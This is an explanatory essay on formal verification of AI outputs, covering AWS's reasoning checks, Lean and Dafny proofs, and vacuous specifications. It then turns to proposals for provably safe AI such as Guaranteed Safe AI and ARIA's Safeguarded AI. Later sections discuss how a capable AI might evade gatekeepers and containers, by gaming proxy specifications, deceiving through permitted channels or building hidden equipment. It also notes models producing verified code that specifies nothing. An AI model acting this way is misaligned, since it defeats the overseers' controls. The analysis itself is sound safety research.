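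However, the policy lets visitors pay up to half of the fee with credits worth a dollar each, which they can buy for 60 cents. Using credits cuts the discount to 25 per cent, so the fee rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, so they can get in.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct and gave plausible reasons. The solver returned Satisfiable and showed a combination of credits and cash that made the answer wrong. A careful person could have found this case, but a solver can find such cases without anyone first suspecting that the credits matter.

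### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", a figure AWS repeated in June 2026. The technical paper reports a similar figure for a different measure.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers, of which 377 were valid, and ran each three times. The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. Accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was only 42.4 per cent, mainly because the service approved just 14.9 per cent of the valid answers.

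The advertised claim may rest on other tests, but a customer would be badly misled to think it means that the service recognises 99 per cent of correct answers. The table compares the service with some alternatives from the same test.

| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Invalid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
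| AWS service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| LINC, an earlier neurosymbolic system | 99.9% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

About one in 18 of the service's approvals was wrong. This rate seems high for a mathematical check partly because the test contained many more wrong answers than a good chatbot would give. Suppose 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers are valid, and the approval rates for valid and invalid answers stay the same. The service would then approve about 14 per cent of all answers, and about 0.6 per cent of those approvals would be wrong. The language model judge would approve about 53 per cent, with about 0.8 per cent wrong. On these assumptions, the service's approvals are only slightly more trustworthy, and it gives far fewer of them. Its clearer advantage is that it prints the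 rules and the translation behind each verdict, so a person can see where an approval went wrong.

The difference could also be larger or smaller. The ten wrongful approvals may have come from as few as four answers, because the researchers ran each answer three times. They made the invalid answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

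Cook and his co-authors defend the low approval rate by arguing that, in regulated businesses, approving a wrong answer does more harm than sending a right one to staff. They add that the chatbot can use the solver's feedback to try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9 to 46 per cent. They concede that tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions and ambiguous pronouns are hard to formalise, that each check takes 5 to 15 seconds, and that vetting the rules takes substantial work.

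### A contradiction in an airline's refund rules

The researchers ran their main test without correcting the rules by hand, but in a separate case study they spent several hours correcting the rules that the service had derived from Ryanair's refund policy. This raised the share of valid answers approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent and eliminated the two wrongful approvals. The case study had only 18 invalid answers, so a checker that approved one in ten of them would still have a 15 per cent chance (0.9^18) of rejecting them all.

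One fault involved an exception. The policy first says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then lists cases in which they do, such as when the airline refuses to let them board. The language model had turned both statements into strict rules, so the solver found that it was impossible for a passenger to be denied boarding. The solver returned the two conflicting rules, which made the fault easy to locate, but someone still had to recognise the first statement as a default rule and decide what its exceptions were.

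Other faults were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight still qualify. The airline has to decide what the policy means, so a better translator could not settle this.

Automatic translation removes much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck that slowed expert systems, but people still need to review the rules it produces. The service derived 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. The first version of XCON delivered to DEC had about half as many rules. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites descriptions that cause ambiguous translations. These tools reduce the work, but passing the tests doesn't show that the rules are right in untested cases.

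### Agents that follow formal rules

A symbolic planner, such as the one in the block-stacking experiment, chooses an agent's actions. Other systems leave the choice to a language model and constrain it with formal rules. *VERAFI* (2025) does this for financial work by putting the rules, in logic and in English, into the agent's prompt. This is simple and quick, but the agent can still break them.

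An and colleagues tried something similar with language models acting as judges. Given formal rules instead of the policy document, the judges' soundness rose from 98.3 to 98.9 per cent, but they approved fewer valid answers. With both, soundness fell to 97.6 per cent. Formal rules in a prompt can evidently make a model a little more cautious, but they don't provide a solver's guarantee.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) checks whether contracts comply with a company's policies. A language model answers narrow questions about the contract, and a logical formula combines the answers into a decision. The system reached 93.4 per cent accuracy in a single run, and 97 per cent of its decisions were identical in all ten runs. A language model that made the decision itself scored 76.1 per cent with the original policy text and 84.4 per cent when it also had a more precise version of the rule. Some of the improvement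 therefore came from clearer wording, which can help even without a solver.

*PL-Guard* (2026) translates a safety policy into ProbLog, a form of Prolog that works with probabilities. In principle, such a system could treat "barely used" as probably opened instead of choosing between opened and unopened. This would represent the uncertainty more accurately, but the shop would have to decide how high the probability must be to count an item as opened.

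### How Lean checks a machine-written proof

Mathematics suits this division of labour better than refunds do, because its terms have exact definitions. Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Given a = 2k and b = 2m, the proof must show that a + b = 2n for some whole number n. The model supplies n = k + m and the algebraic rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean expands this into a proof with every step written out, and its kernel checks each step. If the model had supplied n = k + m + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof, however convincing the accompanying text was.

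Users still have to check Lean proofs for a few loopholes. The word "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof for the time being. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or use a command that relies on compiled code outside the kernel. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how to check a set of published proofs for all three, and how to run them through an independent kernel. A person must then read the formal statement, because if it is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different theorem without reporting an error.

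Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, was the best-known early success. In 2024, it and a second program, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, enough for a silver medal. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language without symbolic tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Former medallists graded its answers.

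The 2025 result shows that a language model can do difficult mathematics without a proof checker. But three experts had to grade the proofs, which is much easier with six answers than with several hundred.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results used computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published Lean versions of many proofs. These cover about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without Lean versions might contain errors.

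The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof checker's kernel catches this kind of mistake because the step after the wrong sign no longer follows.

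Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one that Lean had verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first.

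Formalising the rest may mainly require computing time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents spent about 88 hours on their claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, and only 17 more writing it in Lean and checking it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, has called the problem "apparently" solved but still wants people to examine the proof.

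Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the result is new or interesting, or whether anyone can learn from the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If Lean accepts such a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem but may still not know why it is true, as with the 200-terabyte proof about splitting the whole numbers into two groups.

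### Programs that come with proofs

Programmers can use the same method for code. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, they write a "requires" clause for what must be true of the inputs and an "ensures" clause for what must be true when the code finishes. A language model writes the code and any hints the proof needs, and an SMT solver checks that the code satisfies the "ensures" clause for every input that meets the "requires" clause.

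By 2025, language models were fairly good at writing programs that provably met a formal specification when people supplied the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 such specifications and asked models to write a program for each. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean.

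Most people who want a program have only a description in English, so the model has to write the specification too. Acceptance then means much less. As *VerusEval* (2026) explains, the verifier certifies only that the code meets the conditions supplied in the same file. These two lines of Dafny claim to find the largest number in a list:

```
predicate Correct(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { true }
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int) ensures Correct(nums, m) { m := 0; }
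```

The method returns 0 for every list. Dafny accepts it because the first line defines every answer as correct. A proper specification would require m to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger than m, and Dafny would then reject the method.

### How often accepted proofs left out the specification

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three ways verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the proof, it may accept a proof that has no link to the specification, or the proof may be linked to a specification that doesn't capture what the user wanted, as in the example above.

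To measure the missing links, the researchers reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code and software converts it to Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each of 1,447 programming problems. They then automatically checked each program for at least one "ensures" clause that named a condition defined in the specification. The last two columns of the table cover only programs that Dafny accepted.

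| Problem set | Programs | Accepted by Dafny | Had any "ensures" clause | Clause referred to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The figures in the last column are easy to misread because a clause can be meaningful without naming a separate definition. For example, "ensures r == 2 * x" fully describes a program that doubles a number but would fail the check, while the two-line example would pass. The second-to-last column is firmer evidence. About nine in ten accepted programs, and 95 per cent on HumanEval, specified nothing about their results. For these, Dafny had proved only properties such as that the program would finish and would not read past the end of a list.

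Most of the HumanEval programs were nevertheless right, but the evidence for that is the 93 per cent that passed the set's tests, not the proofs. Vempaty and colleagues criticise reports that give the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the earlier system, whose example prompt had no "ensures" clause for the model to copy. They used only one model, so others might do better or worse.

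They then tested VCG, a coding agent that Emergence AI presents as a product in *VCG*. A pre-launch audit had found that about 27 per cent of the components Dafny accepted failed the check for a linked proof, so the developers made VCG reject such components. Every component then had a linked proof on two sets of Rust problems, but 11.5 per cent of the fully verified programs in one set and 14.8 per cent in the other still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, though the tests or the conversion from Dafny to Rust could also be at fault.

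A stricter test checked the specifications directly by turning each into a program that should accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had verified proofs and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41 per cent) also passed the full set of checks, including this one. So even with correct code and a valid proof, the specification is often not good enough to show that the code is correct.

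Verification can make programs worse. Emergence AI reports that VCG scored 14 to 16 percentage points below plain Claude Opus 4.7 on several sets of Python problems. The company mainly attributes the gap to the model sometimes misreading the request when it writes the specification, so that the code is then proved against the wrong specification. The company adds that some of the problems may have been in the plain model's training data, and that it cannot separate the two effects.

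Software can detect some vacuous proofs. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, from Amazon, describes a tool that identifies which parts of a program and its assumptions a proof actually used. In the two-line example, the proof doesn't depend on the method returning 0, so the tool could flag that line as unconstrained. The tool can also find assumptions that contradict each other, from which a verifier can prove anything.

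### When the formal model doesn't match the code

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, respond in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They welcome the fixes but warn against concluding that the software is now correct. If a language model reads the code and writes its own formal version, the proofs apply to that version, which may leave out an error that can occur in the real program.

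In one test, Claude had to write a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database, and its version of the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same study, descriptions by leading models scored near 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for matching the real systems.

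A good example of a faulty statement starts from a deliberate mistake in algebra. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5, or 45, but the text given to a translation model had 51 instead. The model translated the claim into Lean and declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 go 1, 3, 9, 27. An "if … then" statement is always true when its premise is never true, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. The models that were best at translating correct statements were the most prone to this kind of error.

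Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, meaning that Lean could process them, but only 60.5 per cent faithfully expressed the original statement. They conclude that specifications and models of the code are now the bottleneck, more than proofs. Their company sells help with specifications and so benefits from this conclusion, but their evidence comes from other researchers and agrees with what Vempaty and colleagues found.

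They recommend translating code into logic with a fixed program instead of a language model. An error in a translation rule then affects every program in the same way, and one correction fixes them all. An easier safeguard is to run the formal version and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. This can expose differences but can't prove there are none.

### Errors removed and errors moved

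A sound checker rejects errors of inference, such as a wrong sign, a forgotten case like the park credits, or a conclusion that doesn't follow, whether a person or a model made them. The remaining errors are mostly in the formalisation: a misread word, a missing exception, an impossible premise, or a specification that is too weak. The ten wrongful approvals in the AWS test almost certainly came from such errors or from mislabelled test answers, because an SMT solver rarely gets the logic wrong. A checker would also not catch a false premise in the policy itself, like Robodebt's.

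Researchers are trying to check the translation step automatically. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a statement into logic, back into English and then into logic again. If the two logical versions are equivalent, this is some evidence that the first was faithful. The method doesn't need a person to supply the right answer, but it can miss a misreading that is consistent. In the refund example, the model translates "barely used" into logic as "unopened", and then into English as "the product is unopened". Translating that English back into logic gives "unopened" again, so the two logical versions match even though both are wrong.

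*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible meanings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. It abstains when the check is inconclusive. Its guarantee assumes that a person would accept every meaning it derives, which no proof checker can establish because it is an assumption about English.

The shop could avoid much of the problem by having its chatbot ask the customer, "Have you opened the product?" The answer would supply the variable, so no model would have to interpret "barely used". MYCIN questioned doctors in the same way, though deciding a refund would take only two questions.

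## Automated reasoning as a route to safe advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

A proof checker can stop a chatbot from promising a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. Some researchers want to use the same method to control AI far more capable than people. Under their proposals, such an AI could act only after a small, trusted program accepted the AI's proof that the action was safe.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

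In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that building systems with provable safety is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. They reason that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They also rely on the fact that proofs take little computation to check, and mention a proof checker for one system of formal mathematics written in only 300 lines of Python.

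The proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only such code. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the data centre's chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would each need a separate proof of safety to operate. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and the law would require the checks, much as it requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe.

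Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy this way will not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. They think networks are better than other programs at learning but have no special advantage once training is over. Training can improve a network in small steps because it can calculate how each weight affects the error. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. They therefore suggest the following procedure:

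1. Train a neural network to do the task.
2. Have another AI study the network, work out what method it uses and write that method as ordinary code.
3. Prove that the code meets the specification.
4. Deploy the code instead of the network.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a demonstration in which an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers, then wrote out the network's method as Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact specification, but nobody has one for a good chatbot answer. Researchers have also traced only a small part of what large language models do, so a similar proof for such models is far beyond current methods.

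Tegmark and Omohundro also give a logical argument that proof is necessary. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. The argument works in principle for a computer with finitely many states, where checking every state would itself be a proof. But the proof could be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence of danger. For a machine in the physical world, the violation might also occur only in a model of the axioms that doesn't match the real world.

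### Three parts and their levels

A broader framework came from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 researchers included Tegmark and Omohundro as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about advanced AI. The AI itself can remain a black box. Three other parts provide the guarantee:

- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
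- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss failures. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

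They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
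| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: software that searches automatically for failures | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier may not have covered every case, but it can calculate how much remains. A single system can mix levels, for example by using an exact model of its sensors and a rough one of the people around it.

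### An insulin pump

In an invented example, an insulin pump for someone with diabetes uses a neural network that reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and proposes a dose u, which may be zero. Too much insulin can make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low, so the first specification is that the pump never gives more than 2 units in an hour, measured across any 12 consecutive doses.

A line of ordinary code can enforce this. If s is the total of the last 11 doses, the pump delivers

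dose = min(u, 2 − s).

The last 11 doses and the new one then add up to at most s + (2 − s) = 2. The limit holds at the start, when the pump has delivered nothing, and each new dose preserves it, so it always holds. The proof works whatever dose the network proposes. It needs no model of the patient because it concerns only what the pump delivers, but it assumes that the clock, memory and motor work properly.

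Two units may still be too much for someone whose blood sugar is already low. To prove that the patient comes to no harm, we need to define harm and model the patient. Say that the second specification requires glucose to stay at 4 or above (in millimoles per litre) for the next hour. The world model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 1 and 3, and that exercise lowers it by at most 1 more. All these figures are invented. If the current level is g and the pump gives x units over the hour, the lowest possible result is g − 3x − 1. The verifier therefore allows x units only if

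g − 3x − 1 ≥ 4, or x ≤ (g − 5)/3.

At a reading of 8, the pump may give 1 unit over the hour, and at 11 it may give 2.

If the patient has become unusually sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by 4, one unit and some exercise could bring a reading of 8 down to 3. The proof would still be valid, but the patient would be in danger. The range from 1 to 3 came from measurements of patients, and no proof can show that it covers this patient today. A sensor that reads too high could cause the same failure.

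The designers could be more cautious and allow for a drop of up to 6 per unit. The pump could then give only 1 unit at a reading of 11, and a patient who responds weakly to insulin would have high blood sugar for longer. Neither specification covers this harm. A pump that never delivered insulin would meet both specifications at least as often as any other pump, even though its user could die. The designers would need a third specification for high blood sugar, and if the range of possible patients were wide enough, there might be no dose that satisfies all three.

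### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build adequate models for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to prove that the lander would not fail because of bugs in its code. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so proofs about code could remove at most a fifth of the risk.

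Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to people, we would have to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, estimates that such predictions would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

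Even a perfect model needs accurate information about the starting conditions. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, with errors that people had to correct by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from observations.

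In a discussion on LessWrong, Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models for their own fields. Another participant objected that engineers use different approximations for each problem and rely on experiments to choose them. Someone who knew only quantum theory, for example, could not predict all the ways water freezes under pressure. A third participant thought that a computer with unlimited power could calculate water's freezing point from known physics, but probably agreed with the objection to formal verification. That objection seems right, because a verifier needs models that real computers can use. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that people could prove such guarantees only for imaginary AI systems that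 need an infeasible amount of computing power.

Omohundro's better reply was that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, as the seL4 team did with its kernel, instead of verifying whatever already exists. They can also choose narrower goals. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove, without simulating a human body, that it rejects every match. One commenter complained that Dickson had ignored this option and attacked a much harder goal. But the list would not include a newly designed virus. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that estimates whether any given sequence could cause harm, and Dickson's objection does apply to that system.

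### Margins and probabilities

Proponents also reply that a model can be useful without being exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as the pump's model does, and the verifier can check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible to build. Choosing the range is difficult. A self-driving car that assumed any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment would be safe but hardly move in a city.

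Another option is to include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The pump takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in 100,000, the guarantee is 99.7 per cent for a day but only about 35 per cent for a year. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year would require ε to be about one in ten million. Someone has to estimate ε from data, and testing can rarely confirm such small probabilities, especially for situations that have never occurred.

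Dickson accepts estimates, which engineers use for bridges and aircraft, but objects to calling them guarantees. He says that advocates of guaranteed safe AI are mostly hoping for failure rates of zero. That fits much of what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include probabilities in their definition. They argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down in a world model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is a good argument for using world models, but it doesn't make the models accurate.

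They also make a more ambitious argument. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. If an AI can have such a model, they reason, people can build one too. However, people might not be able to read the AI's model. A guarantee also has to cover everything that might go wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works.

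Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn models that a verifier can use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic summary of their surroundings as they learn and track how far it differs from what they observe. The paper cites earlier work on each part but presents the combination as a vision.

Checks during use can catch some of the remaining errors. The pump could compare its predictions with new readings and stop if glucose fell faster than the model allowed, although insulin already in the patient's body would keep working. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring, along with a simple backup system for machines that can't safely switch off.

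### Defining harm

Many kinds of harm have no formal definition. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. To prove that a chatbot will never spread misinformation, we would first have to decide whether such a photograph counts, and then model what people all over the world might do with the chatbot's answers.

The problem also arises in software, where exact models are possible. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. Proving that this can't happen would require a description of every system the program might affect.

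Designers can use a measurable substitute for harm, such as a glucose level, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the substitute while causing the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two versions conflict. It may also be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than of its parts, as "the car doesn't hit anything" is simpler than a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. They also suggest having a neural network learn what a word like "harm" refers to and putting the result into a logical formula. People could read the formula but would still have to trust what the network had learned.

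### Cost and competition

AI with safety proofs also has to compete with AI without them. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a plan to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A company that waited for proofs could lose to competitors that didn't wait.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the work is needed only once, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. They also expect AI to write most of the proofs. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 language models would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD. The machine-checked proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 suggest that this forecast was about right. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications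 before it became superhuman. The many verified programs with weak or missing specifications support this doubt.

Laws could remove the competitive disadvantage if they applied everywhere. *Provably Safe AI* calls for a ban on AI with human-level general ability unless its developer can give a numerical limit on the risk. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a global standard for hardware, because an AI that can't run on compliant chips could run on others.

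### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead writer of the 2024 framework, and will end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only outputs that came with a proof.

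In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award to a non-profit that would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He had also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be chosen.

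ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That aim assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

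Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and other formal models. The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit for this, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about the funding, lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified defences and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them.

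By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and had opened a rolling call for more. Its programme page did not yet report any measured results from these projects. Of the earlier projects on physical systems, the page highlighted one on medicine supply chains, in which researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains work. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't show that an AI can run a supply chain with a guarantee.

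Ammann's best evidence comes from HACMS, a programme that DARPA ran about a decade ago. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. HACMS showed that proof can protect conventional software outside the laboratory. The new programme is testing whether AI can make such proofs cheap enough for much larger systems.

### Verifying only what surrounds an AI

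Verified software and hardware could be valuable even if the AI remained a black box. A verified container could prevent an agent from reading files or contacting computers it has no permission to use, as long as the hardware worked as the proof assumed. Verified login systems would make it harder to steal a model. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that people can switch off remotely.

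Verified defences would protect against other people's AI as well. A water company that removed the bugs from its control software would be safer whether or not anyone else did the same, so the benefit doesn't depend on a global agreement. Even *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports this work, though not as a substitute for other AI safety research.

A container restricts only the routes it covers. An agent with permission to send email could still deceive the person who reads it, just as the pump's hourly limit allows a dose that is wrong for the patient. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. Dickson adds that users can't easily tell whether the machine or online chatbot they are using is the one the proof describes. He thinks checking this would take intensive and continuous inspections, and Ammann lists it among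 the programme's open problems.

People can also undermine a correct system. Tegmark and Omohundro mention reports that the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years, a weakness that a lock proven to open only with the right code would not have fixed.

Finally, an AI might avoid the verified systems. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term design assumes that every AI runs on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that infrastructure was in place would be the most dangerous.
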